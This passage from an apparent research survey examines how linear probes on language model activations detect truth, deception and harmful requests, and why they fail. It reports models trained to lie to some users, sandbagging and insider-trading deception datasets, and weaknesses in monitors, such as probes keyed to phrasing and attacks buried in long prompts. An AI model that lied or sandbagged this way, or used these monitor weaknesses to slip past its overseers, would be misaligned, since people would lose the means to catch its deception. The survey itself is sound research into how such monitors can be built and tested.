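One score must be higher than the other or the two must tie, so the AUROCs sum to exactly 1. A probe with an AUROC of 0.1 for detecting truth therefore has an AUROC of 0.9 for detecting the prescribed answer, whatever the model has learned.

A truth probe that had followed the prescribed answer all along would score far below chance on a deceptive model, so such a score alone doesn't show that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it. Jayabahu mentions other researchers' published below-chance results but doesn't claim that this aliasing caused them.

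Aliasing can also arise within a single instruction. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told models to judge statements correctly or incorrectly, and fitted a separate probe for each instruction to predict the "True" or "False" the model should output. The probes worked under every instruction. Long and colleagues inferred that the model keeps its factual information when told to deceive, and that later layers switch the answer. But under the deceptive instruction, the required output is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe that predicts one also predicts the other if its sign is reversed. The activations contain the information, but this experiment can't show whether the probe's direction encodes the fact or the coming answer.

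### Fitting the probe on both roles

The remedy in the game is to train the probe on rival trials too, still labelled with the secret bit. Jayabahu tested this on models trained on the game by reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for telling allies the truth and lying to rivals, and on models that were only told to lie to rivals. The table gives last-layer AUROCs for truth on rival trials.

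| Model | Rivals who got a false answer (%) | Probe fitted on allies | Probe fitted on both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded | 100 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100 | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rewarded | 99.6 | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7 | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, same answer to every rival | 46.5 | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded, same answer to every rival | 53.5 | 0.969 | 1.000 |

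The first row averages three training runs. The secret bit was still fully recoverable in all of these models, even where the ally-fitted probe ranked almost every pair of trials in the wrong order.

The models in the last two rows never learned to lie to rivals. They gave every rival the same answer regardless of the bit, so about half of those answers were false. Their ally-fitted probes still ranked the truth fairly well. Aliasing therefore doesn't force a probe to reverse on rival trials, where its behaviour depends on the model.

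The ally-fitted probe's accuracy on rival trials also depends on the layer. In the rewarded Gemma model, which has 42 layers, this probe decoded the truth correctly on those trials up to layer 16 and began to fail around layers 24 to 26. The two probes' directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 in the layers tested up to 16, but only 0.53 at the last layer. The better probe is therefore not just the ally-fitted one with its sign reversed, which would give a similarity of −1. It also can't be combining the prescribed answer with the user's role, because the true bit is the exclusive-or of those two, and no linear probe can compute an exclusive-or from its two inputs alone.

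The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the probe fitted on both roles had 700 examples and the ally-fitted one about 350. The amount of data is probably not the main reason for the gap, since more ally trials would contain the same ambiguity, but Jayabahu did not compare the probes with equal numbers of examples. Fitting a probe on both roles also requires labelled examples of the model lying, which someone monitoring a model that has never been caught lying may not have.

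### Two probes with perfect scores on allies

Researchers often compare prompts or training stages by fitting a new probe for each. Jayabahu found that this can create differences that a single probe doesn't show. The test kept the weights of Llama-3.1-8B fixed and varied the instruction about rivals across 15 wordings. The mildest asked the model to consider whether revealing the value was wise, and the strongest demanded a lie on every request. The model answered with the bit instead of a coded letter.

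When Jayabahu fitted a new probe on ally trials for each wording, the AUROC for truth on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. Jayabahu then fitted one probe on a reference wording and applied it unchanged to the other 14. This frozen probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000 and never reversed. For the wording with the largest gap between the two probes, both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the new probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one scored 0.986.

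A researcher who had only the refitted probes would probably conclude that some wordings reverse how the model encodes truth. Two wordings that each led the model to lie to about 80 per cent of rivals gave refitted scores of 0.998 and 0.080, so differences in behaviour don't explain the spread.

A frozen probe can also mislead. Jayabahu took directions fitted on both roles in the original game and applied them to a version in which a rewarded Gemma model had to work out the bit. Their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while newly fitted probes reached 1.000 by layer 24.

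### A bit in the prompt and a bit the model must infer

Since the prompt states the secret bit, the successful probe may be reading a retained copy of a word in the prompt. A model that lies reliably in this game must encode the bit to state its opposite, so finding the bit in its activations is not surprising. A monitor used outside this game would have to detect truths that the prompt does not state.

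The version with an inferred bit addresses part of this problem. In one prompt, queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the overflow bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q, so the bit is 0. Other prompts reverse the rule or swap the numbers, so neither the rule nor the numbers alone determine the bit. In a Gemma-2-9B model instructed to lie to rivals, a probe fitted on both roles was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24. When the bit was stated in the prompt, it was readable by layer 4. The delay is evidence that the probe was not reading a copied word.

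However, in one of these runs the model lied to only 54.5 per cent of rivals and told the truth to only 73.3 per cent of allies. Three attempts to train a model to lie reliably about an inferred bit failed. The clearest result, perfect recovery from a model that always lies to rivals, therefore covers only bits in the prompt.

To test whether the model uses the bit that the probe decodes, Jayabahu added the successful probe's direction to the rewarded Gemma model's activations, at strengths up to 1.35 times the typical size of an activation vector. At most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals became truthful. In the instructed Gemma model, when the bit was 1, the share of truthful answers to rivals ranged from 37 to 52 per cent under the same kind of intervention, and from 16 to 93 per cent with the ally-fitted direction. The direction that decoded the truth better therefore had less influence on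 the answer. Either model may still use the bit along another direction, so these results don't show that it ignores the truth.

### Opposite day

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, met the same problem with general knowledge. They asked Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, supplied both possible answers, and recorded the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". They then fitted a linear classifier to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. If $\phi(q,a)$ is its score for answer $a$ to question $q$, the margin is

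$$\text{margin} = \sum_q \big[\phi(q, a_{\text{correct}}) - \phi(q, a_{\text{incorrect}})\big]$$

A negative margin means that, overall, incorrect answers lie further along the "factual" direction than correct ones.

The margin was clearly positive for new questions with no earlier conversation. Lampinen and colleagues then put a short script before the questions, in which the user announced that it was opposite day and asked for every answer to be reversed. Two examples followed, one of which placed all the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. The margin shrank after the announcement and turned negative after the examples. A direction for ethics, fitted in the same way, also reversed, as did both directions in another model, Qwen3 14B, though less cleanly.

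Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their direction had tracked the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one because developers train models to answer factually. They therefore refitted the direction on the generic questions both with and without the opposite-day script, always labelling answers by whether they were true. This is the same remedy as fitting on both allies and rivals.

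### Reversals during a conversation

The repaired direction tracked truth despite the opposite-day instruction, but it still reversed in two other conversations. One was a published conversation about whether the model is conscious, and the other was a role-play in which the assistant described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. Another model or a script had written the assistant's lines, and Lampinen and colleagues replayed them as though Gemma had written them.

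The margin for generic facts stayed roughly the same in both conversations. For questions about the topic under discussion, it became negative. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way, as the percentages of correct answers show:

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
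| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

The chakras result is more convincing than the one about whether a model has subjective experiences, because people can reasonably dispute the correct answer to that question. The generic facts serve as a control, since their margin should also have collapsed if a long conversation had simply disrupted the activations.

Lampinen and colleagues varied the conversation to find out what causes the reversal:

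- **Self-generated replies.** They repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies. The reversal was similar.
- **An argument.** In a script where two copies of a language model debate whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on whose turn it was.
- **A correction.** After the chakras conversation, they added an exchange in which the user mentions an evaluation and the assistant criticises its earlier replies. The margin for chakras questions moved back towards the truth, but not all the way.
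- **Fiction.** A story about a civilisation inside the sun, written at the user's request, hardly changed the margin. A story about a language model with Gemma's name becoming conscious changed it somewhat more, but still much less than the conversations did.

The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and largely absent in the 4-billion one, perhaps because the smaller model is worse at following a long context.

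The effect of steering could also change during a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a separate direction just before the answer, to predict whether the correct answer was "Yes". With no earlier conversation, adding this direction made "Yes" more likely. After the chakras conversation, it made "Yes" less likely on chakras questions. After the consciousness conversation, its effect on consciousness questions was much the same as with no earlier conversation. An intervention tested in one long conversation may therefore work differently in another. The experiment also doesn't show whether Gemma uses the factuality direction, which came from a different position in the text.

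### Whether the probe measured something else

One explanation for the reversals is that the probe never measured truth. This fits the original opposite-day result well, since adding examples that broke the correlation fixed the probe for that case. It could also explain the later reversals if some other property still matched the truth in all the training examples. One candidate is whether the speaker sincerely claims the statement, because the assistant endorses its false answers in the chakras conversation but not on opposite day, when everyone understands that they are false.

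von Klinski and colleagues tested this kind of explanation with 15 characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. For each question they collected a true answer from the ordinary assistant and a false one from the character. At first each answer came with the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. They then placed both answers after the character's prompt. In two further tests, the false answer matched either a character's private belief (Nora thinks that 7 × 6 is 13) or, in the bracket test described earlier, a required format. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

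| What the probe was fitted on | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Private belief | Required format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| The reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Facts, plus questions with an order to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

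Von Klinski and colleagues designed the last probe. It resembles the repaired factuality direction because its training data include cases where the true answer disobeys an instruction. Its perfect scores in the last two columns are partly due to that design. Its score of 0.976 with the character prompts is more informative, because its training data included no such characters. This suggests that many of the other probes' failures came from how researchers fitted those probes.

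Tracking obedience can't fully explain these results. The probe in the top row tracked the required format instead of the truth, yet did well with the character prompts. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect in the tests for private belief, format and how likely the model was to produce an answer, but scored only 0.171 with the character prompts. There is probably another correlate of truth that has not been identified.

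In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) prompted a model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that the user expects false statements. On this dataset, probes fitted on ordinary facts, logic, fiction and ethics scored about 0.55, so they followed neither the truth nor the user's expectation. A single probe fitted on all the datasets together did well on each of them. But the paper counts a true statement as the lie in this dataset, because it violates what the user expects. The combined probe's results therefore show that one direction can fit the paper's definition of honesty across the datasets, but not that this direction tracks truth in the sense that applies to the secret bit.

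### Whether the model is playing a role

Lampinen and colleagues favour the explanation that the activations follow the role the model is playing. This accounts for why the activations swing during the argument, and why replayed conversations have about the same effect as ones the model generates itself. It also helps explain why stories have little effect, since the assistant can write a story without adopting its claims.

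In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) provide evidence against the simple view that truth probes track the expected answer rather than the truth. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures and applied a truth probe to false statements that the figure would have believed, such as Darwin's belief that an aether transmits light. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, scores for the period's false beliefs rose by only 0.05, even after further training on 300 in-character answers. Character prompts alone also caused little change, although the model played the part convincingly.

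Other kinds of training had larger effects. A more intensive method of character training raised the probe's score by 0.12. In emergent misalignment, training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave more widely. This raised the probe's score for falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28. When challenged, the lightly trained historical characters defended 14 per cent of their false claims, while the misaligned model defended 56 per cent. A role can therefore change a model's outputs without changing a truth probe's scores much.

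Differences in setup might reconcile this result with the conversations. Sturgeon and colleagues put the statements in the user's message rather than the assistant's, but moving them there made no significant difference. Their role prompts also openly describe a character, whereas in the chakras conversation the assistant has already made a series of false claims in its own name. If open pretence has a weak effect, as the stories suggest, the two results may be compatible, but nobody has tested this by varying only whether the pretence is open.

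Differences in layer and prompt format further complicate the comparison. Sturgeon and colleagues fitted their probe on plain statements without chat formatting. On chat prompts, it reached an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56 but fell to chance at layers 24 to 30. Von Klinski and colleagues used a similar probe at layer 18 of the same model and got an AUROC of only 0.607 with the character prompts. That low score may have more to do with the chat format than with the characters.

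### Whether the direction changes its meaning

A third explanation is that the model still encodes truth, but along a different direction in each context. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that even a simple instruction to judge correctness changes the geometry of truth probes and how well they generalise.

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, tried to measure how a relevant passage in the prompt changes a model's representation of truth. For each statement, they subtracted the activations for a false completion from those for a true one, with and without the passage, and measured the angle between the two resulting vectors. The vectors were almost perpendicular in early layers and became more similar in the middle layers, but were never identical. The angle was larger when the passage contradicted what the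 model had learned in training.

This is weaker evidence about truth than it appears. The completions either supported or refuted the statement, so for any one statement, "true minus false" is the same as "support minus refute", or its reverse. Swapping all the truth labels would reverse both vectors and leave every angle unchanged. The angles may therefore describe how a passage changes the encoding of support and refutation rather than truth. Even if the vectors encode truth, a rotation of less than 90 degrees would weaken a probe along the original vector, and only a larger one would reverse its scores.

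### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A decisive experiment needs conversations in which the truth, the role's view and the expected answer differ. A researcher could start with conversations like the one about chakras and choose questions that the model answers correctly when there is no earlier conversation. The role should be right about half of these questions and wrong about the rest. Putting an opposite-day instruction before half the questions of each kind would separate the role's view from the expected answer. As in the test with the characters, the probe should score both answers to each question in the same context.

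The researcher would first apply an existing truth probe unchanged. Next, they would fit a new probe on several of these conversations, using the truth as the label, and test it on a conversation they had left out. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Existing probe | New probe on the conversation left out |
|---|---|---|
| The probe measures the expected answer | Scores reverse when the opposite-day instruction is added | Reads the truth |
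| The probe measures the role's view | Scores follow the role, with or without the instruction | Reads the truth, if the model also encodes it separately from the role |
| The direction's meaning changes with context | Scores follow no single label across conversations | Fails, although a probe fitted within that conversation works |

If even a probe fitted within the conversation failed, the model might have stopped encoding the truth, or it might encode the truth in a way that a linear probe can't detect.

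The probe from von Klinski and colleagues would be a good starting point. It worked across 15 characters, which is evidence that the representation it reads doesn't completely change meaning when a system prompt assigns the role. But they tested it only on single questions, and they note that models in ordinary use often drift into such roles over long conversations.

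## Probes tested on new datasets, wordings and models

Many of the truth probes in the previous section failed when researchers tested them on data chosen to separate truth from something that normally accompanies it. In ordinary use, a probe that monitors a language model has to handle text from other sources, unfamiliar wording and new versions of the model, usually several of these at once.

Researchers test probes under such shifts in two ways. In a transfer test, they fit a probe on one dataset and apply it unchanged to another to see whether it still works. In a refitting test, they fit a new probe on part of the shifted data and test it on the rest to see whether the activations still separate the two classes.

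Earlier researchers had found that truth probes fitted on ordinary statements can fail on negated ones. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) fitted new probes on negated statements, and these separated true from false as well as before. The model still encoded the difference, so the fault lay in the old probes. They may have relied on familiar associations between words, such as "Paris" and "France", which are present both in the true statement "Paris is in France" and in the false statement "Paris is not in France".

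| Old probe on the new data | New probe on the new data | What may have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Whatever the old probe reads still tracks the label |
| Fails | Works | The old probe relied on something that no longer tracks the label, or the encoding has moved |
| Fails | Fails | The activations no longer separate the classes, or the new probe read the wrong layer or had poor training data |

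None of these results is enough to show that a broken correlation caused a failure. To show that, a researcher has to keep the core feature fixed, change only the features that correlated with it in training, and check whether the probe's output changes.

### Truth probes refitted on altered statements

Haller and colleagues ran refitting tests on ten language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used four datasets: True-False, which contains simple statements on topics such as cities and animals, and three sets of questions (MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA), whose questions they joined to a right or wrong answer. They then altered the text in several ways:

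- They inserted one to five typing errors, or a stray punctuation mark every 5 to 25 characters.
- They negated the statement, which reverses its truth value.
- They changed the word order to resemble the speech of Yoda, the Star Wars character.
- They translated the text into French or Spanish by machine.

To put these changes on one scale, they used perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. For a text of $N$ tokens (words or pieces of words) $u_1,\dots,u_N$, it is

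$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln P(u_i\mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. High perplexity suggests a text is unlike the training data. Haller and colleagues checked this on a model whose training data are public. Altered versions with higher perplexity tended to contain word sequences that appeared less often in those data (a correlation of −0.69).

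For each version of a dataset, they fitted a linear probe and a small neural network to the activations at the last token. They also asked the model whether each statement was correct and compared the probabilities of the two possible replies. For each model and dataset, they then fitted a straight line relating AUROC to average perplexity. A negative slope means true and false statements become harder to separate as the text becomes less familiar. The table gives slopes for two sizes of Llama 3.1.

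| Dataset | Neural-network probe, 8B | Neural-network probe, 70B | Model's own judgement, 8B | Model's own judgement, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-False | −0.43 | −1.53 | −0.64 | −0.37 |
| TruthfulQA | −0.46 | −2.22 | −1.25 | −1.36 |
| OpenBookQA | −0.77 | −1.77 | −0.78 | −0.73 |
| MMLU | −1.76 | −5.30 | −1.95 | −0.92 |

The scale of these slopes is unclear. Haller and colleagues call them standardised, which would normally mean the change in AUROC, in standard deviations, when perplexity rises by one standard deviation. With a single predictor, a standardised slope equals the correlation coefficient and can't fall below −1, but several of these do. The slopes show the direction of the effect, but not how much AUROC is lost.

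This also makes comparisons between datasets and models risky. Suppose the slopes are per unit of perplexity, and typing errors reduce AUROC by 0.2 in two models. If perplexity rises by 40 in one and 10 in the other, the second model's slope is four times as steep for the same drop in AUROC. The results by topic would fit this explanation. Professional medicine has a slope of −2.25 and a perplexity of only 5 before the text is altered, while electrical engineering has a slope of −0.20 and a perplexity of 19. Haller and colleagues suggest instead that better coverage in the training data does little for robustness.

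The last column of the table is hard to reconcile with the probe results, which suggest that the largest model encodes truth least robustly. On the same altered statements, the 70B model's own judgements deteriorated much more slowly than the probe's. The slopes for its judgements were also flatter than the 8B model's on three of the four datasets, though only slightly on OpenBookQA. The model apparently had information that the probe missed, and the choice of layers may be one reason. Haller and colleagues tested layers 16, 20, 24 and 28, the eighth from last and the last. In a model with 80 layers, this leaves out everything between layers 28 and 72. Sturgeon and colleagues' truth probe worked at a layer within this gap on a closely related 70B model.

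A probe that has learned nothing can also have a flat slope. The linear probes for the smallest Gemma 3 model had slopes and standard errors of zero on all four datasets, which could mean either that they were perfectly robust or that they had learned nothing. Haller and colleagues excluded the smallest Llama model from their comparison of sizes for a similar reason, since its AUROC was only 0.59 before any alteration.

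### Shallow knowledge or unreadable statements

Haller and colleagues conclude that language models learn shallow knowledge, tied to the form in which they learned a fact. But a person who knows a fact well may also fail to recognise it when there is a punctuation mark after every fifth character. A typing error can also make the label wrong by changing the fact, for instance by altering a digit in a date.

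They checked whether the effect was limited to facts the model hadn't learned. On MMLU questions that the 8B model answered correctly, the probe's slope was −0.67, compared with −0.53 for all questions. However, the model gave those correct answers to the original questions, so they show that it had learned the facts but not that it could parse the altered versions.

The model might also need more layers to process a garbled statement. Haller and colleagues chose the layer that worked best on the original statements and used it for every altered version. If typing errors delay the representation of a statement's meaning until a later layer, AUROC at the chosen layer will fall even if a later layer separates true statements from false ones well.

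Translation is better evidence for their conclusion. It lowered AUROC more than the other changes did, without measurably raising perplexity. Llama 3.1 handles both French and Spanish, so difficulty processing the text is a less plausible explanation for the drop. However, machine translation errors could have changed whether some statements were true.

The probes may also have measured something other than knowledge from the start. Language models usually assign higher probability to true statements than to false ones. Von Klinski and colleagues reversed this by showing models example questions with a scoring rule that rewarded wrong answers, which made a wrong answer to the next question more likely than the right one. Some existing truth probes then tracked likelihood instead of truth. If the probes in the refitting tests also relied partly on likelihood, typing errors could have removed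 that cue by making every statement improbable. Nobody has tested this, so a broken correlation is only a possible cause here.

To help decide between these explanations, researchers could ask the model to restore each garbled statement, then fit probes at every layer to the garbled versions of those it restored correctly. If true and false statements were still hard to separate, the case for shallow knowledge would be much stronger.

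### Medical questions in other styles and from other exams

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) tests whether probes that detect correct answers to medical questions still work when the writing style changes. The researchers took 500 questions from MedQA, a dataset based on US medical licensing exams, and paired each with a right and a wrong answer. A language model rewrote each question in the style of a textbook, a patient, a clinical note and an informal internet post. The researchers trained probes on the textbook versions for four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, then tested them on other questions in all four styles.

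The average AUROC was 0.775 on textbook versions and 0.095 lower in the other styles. It fell most on clinical notes, by 0.144, and fell by 0.079 on informal posts. Both styles had average perplexities above 50, compared with about 9 for textbook versions. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the brittleness found by Haller and colleagues applies to some kinds of alteration but not to broad changes of style.

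However, the probe's AUROC was initially only 0.275 above chance, and it lost about a third of that advantage on average and about half on clinical notes. Mishra and colleagues also used the test questions to pick the best layer separately for each style. Under other rules for choosing the layer, the average drop in AUROC ranged from 0.080 to 0.160.

Changing the medical specialty mattered much less. A probe fitted on seven specialties lost only 0.031 AUROC when tested on eight others. The textbook probe lost more when the exam changed: 0.12 on the medical questions in MMLU and 0.21 on MedMCQA, a set from Indian entrance exams, where it was only slightly better than guessing.

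To find out what was different about MedMCQA, Mishra and colleagues rewrote 100 of its questions in MedQA's format and left the answers unchanged. The AUROC was 0.559, against 0.561 before, so the question format was not the problem. They argue by elimination that the cause is probably how the examiners wrote the wrong answers. For example, the probe might have learned to detect some property that wrong answers have in MedQA but lack in MedMCQA.

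This would be a broken correlation, but they did not isolate such a property or change it while keeping correctness fixed. The models might also know fewer of the answers in MedMCQA, which would leave less for any probe to find. Comparing the transferred probe with one fitted and tested on MedMCQA would help separate these explanations.

Style is a clearer case because the rewriting was meant to change little else. A probe trained on the same number of questions, but in a mixture of all four styles, recovered 0.061 of the AUROC that the textbook probe lost on the other three. Much of the loss therefore came from the narrow range of styles in the training set, and the activations still contained usable information. This does not mean that the textbook probe relied on a spurious feature, since textbook style accompanied right and wrong answers equally and could not have predicted the label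 by itself.

### Language proficiency in other collections of essays

A probe can also exploit differences between the datasets in its training mixture. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes to predict language learners' proficiency from their essays. The essays came from nine collections in seven languages and were graded on the standard European scale. The probes used activations from seven models that turn texts into vectors.

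They measured agreement with the human grades with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It weights each error by the square of its size, so confusing the lowest of the five levels with the highest counts 16 times as much as being off by one level.

When Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan trained and tested a probe on essays from the same nine collections, its average score was 0.587. When they left one collection out of training and tested the probe on it, the average was 0.379. The score of a baseline that used only the lengths of essays, sentences and words fell from 0.446 to 0.336, so the probe's lead over the baseline shrank from 0.141 to 0.043.

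One possible explanation is that the probe may have learned to recognise the language or the exam topic and guess the usual grade. This would work fairly well on the training mixture, because 775 of the 806 essays in the Italian collection have one of two lower-middle grades, and 373 of the 488 in one of the English collections have one of the top two. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan propose this kind of explanation, but leaving out a collection changes the language, the topic, the graders and the mix of grades all at once. They did not test these changes separately, so the broken correlation is a plausible but unproven explanation.

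Other factors could contribute to the drop. Kappa depends on the exact grades, not just the essays' order, so a probe that ranked a new collection perfectly would still score badly if that collection's graders were stricter. Kappa also tends to be lower when grades vary little, as they do within some of these collections. Comparing rankings within each collection would show how much of the proficiency signal remains.

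### When a probe for harmful requests reads the phrasing

Probes that detect harmful requests provide the clearest evidence of a broken correlation. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on harmful requests from one dataset and harmless requests from another. The probes correctly classified more than 98 per cent of new prompts from the same datasets, but often failed on other datasets. One probe on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model flagged only 0.4 per cent of the harmful requests in the AdvBench dataset.

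Wang and colleagues then changed the content and the phrasing separately. They had a language model replace the harmful part of each request but keep the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B, trained to distinguish the original AdvBench requests from ordinary instructions, still flagged about 79 per cent of these harmless versions as harmful. When the language model rephrased the harmless versions without changing their meaning, the probe flagged only 4 per cent.

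That last step changed only the phrasing of harmless requests, so it meets the test for a broken correlation. In the training data, harmful requests shared a way of phrasing that harmless ones lacked, and the probe had learned to use it. Simple classifiers that counted words and short phrases were nearly as accurate as the probes on the original collections, so the phrasing provided enough information to fit the labels.

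Specific words also affected the probes. The XSTest collection includes harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. The probes flagged 40 to 80 per cent of these requests.

The experiments show what the probes learned, but they leave open how well the models represent harmfulness. A model could represent it well along a direction that the probe missed because other cues also predicted the training labels, as in the example where a bird probe followed the background. To find out, researchers need to train probes on data in which phrasing and alarming words do not predict the label.

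Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used XSTest, which contains harmless requests with alarming words and harmful requests with similar words, such as how to kill a person. Tsatsos fitted probes to separate harmful from harmless requests on most of these groups, then tested them on a group with different alarming words. The average AUROC for four models was between 0.878 and 0.931, while the best classifier that saw only the text reached 0.728, so the probes evidently detected something beyond the words.

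The probes' advantage over the text classifier was smaller on another collection, OR-Bench. The probes distinguished toxic requests from harmless ones that sound harmful with AUROCs of 0.669 to 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text classifier. At their default cut-off, the probes flagged 59 to 81 per cent of the toxic requests, 29 to 42 per cent of the harmless requests that sounded harmful, and at most 3 per cent of ordinary instructions.

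Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly respond to how harmful a request looks. This is plausible, but unlike Wang and colleagues, Tsatsos did not edit individual requests to change only how harmful they looked. OR-Bench requests differ from XSTest requests in other ways, and their labels come from automated moderation, which may have misjudged some of the alarming requests.

### The same probe on a retrained model

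Tsatsos mainly asked whether a probe still works after developers train the model further. Developers had trained each of the four models further to make two successors, a chat model and a reasoning model. They made the reasoning model by distillation, which here means training on worked answers from a stronger model. Tsatsos applied each original probe unchanged to both successors.

The AUROC hardly changed, with differences from −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and from −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench. The activations had changed, though. The direction from the average safe request to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees.

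A rotation of this size does not necessarily make a probe much worse. If the two classes form round clusters of equal width and the direction separating them rotates by an angle $\theta$ away from the probe's direction, the probe retains $\cos\theta$ of the separation, or 87 per cent for 30 degrees. On the distilled models, the probes retained 88 to 98 per cent of the separation that a newly fitted probe achieved. This was more than expected from the angles, probably because part of the rotation was in directions that do not affect the probe's output. Directions unrelated to safety had rotated by similar amounts, so the angle alone is a poor reason to discard a probe.

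This success reveals little about what the probe detects. The requests were the same before and after retraining, so any correlation between being harmful and sounding harmful was still there. A probe that relied entirely on alarming phrasing could do as well on this test as one that detected harm.

Probe scores can also shift while AUROC stays stable. After distillation, the transferred probes flagged 38 to 68 per cent of the harmless requests that sounded harmful, up from 29 to 42 per cent. A cut-off that Tsatsos set to catch 90 per cent of the unsafe requests in XSTest caught only 19 to 34 per cent of the toxic ones in OR-Bench. In the medical study, the best cut-off for one model ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style of the question. A monitor therefore needs a new cut-off for each kind of data, even if it still ranks examples well.

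Retraining can also change how widely a probe applies. Ying and colleagues tested whether truth probes could detect sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Probes transferred between ordinary truth and sycophancy much better in models before chat training than after it. They infer that chat training moves the encoding of sycophancy away from the encoding of other kinds of truth. A developer who retests a probe only on its original examples would miss such a change.

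### Deception probes and the choice of directions

Deception probes have had some success on new data. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) fitted a probe on role-play scenarios in which Llama-3.1-8B was either honest or deceptive, then tested it on three datasets from earlier work on strategic deception by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). Two of these datasets concern insider trading. The model reports on its trades in one and has to confirm its account in the other. The third concerns sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test.

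The probe's AUROC was 0.874 for confirming the account, 0.706 for the trading report and 0.606 for sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars also fitted new probes to each new dataset, using only the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most (the top principal components). These new probes had AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.95. The information was therefore present within directions found in the role-play data, but the original probe had combined those directions in a way that did not transfer.

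They propose that transfer depends on which directions a probe is allowed to use. In the bird example, the probe fitted on perfectly correlated photos mixed the bird's direction, $u$, with the background's, $v$. If the researcher removes $v$ before fitting the probe, the same photos and labels produce a probe for the bird.

Yoo and Skapars tested whether such a subset existed for deception by adding directions one at a time. At each step they fitted a probe to the role-play data alone and kept the direction that most improved its performance on part of the target data. With only 8 to 15 directions, AUROC on the rest of the target data rose by about 0.22 for the trading report and 0.23 for sandbagging.

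This search needs labelled examples from the new dataset, which a developer preparing for unknown forms of deception would not have. Yoo and Skapars therefore tried a method that uses only the role-play data. They showed a language model the examples at both ends of each direction and asked it to describe how they differed and judge whether that difference would generalise. A probe restricted to the 19 best-rated directions reached 0.881 on the trading report, closing most of the gap to the earlier search, but only 0.662 on sandbagging.

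*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports that probes for deception and sycophancy transferred better when researchers restricted them to the main directions that distinguish different personas.

The choice of which directions to keep clearly affects transfer, but this doesn't establish what the discarded directions encode. The language model's descriptions suggest that the original probe relied on surface details of the role-play scenarios. Yoo and Skapars did not test this by varying those details while holding honesty fixed, and they studied only one model and one training dataset. The original probe probably transferred poorly because of a broken correlation. The evidence for this is stronger than in the medical or proficiency studies because the refitted probes rule out a lack of information as the cause.

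### Attacks hidden in long prompts

A probe can fail even if it recognises the right feature, as Google DeepMind found with its Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. They then tested the probes on prompts with a harmful request placed before, after or between large amounts of code. Prompts made this way from ordinary coding requests averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

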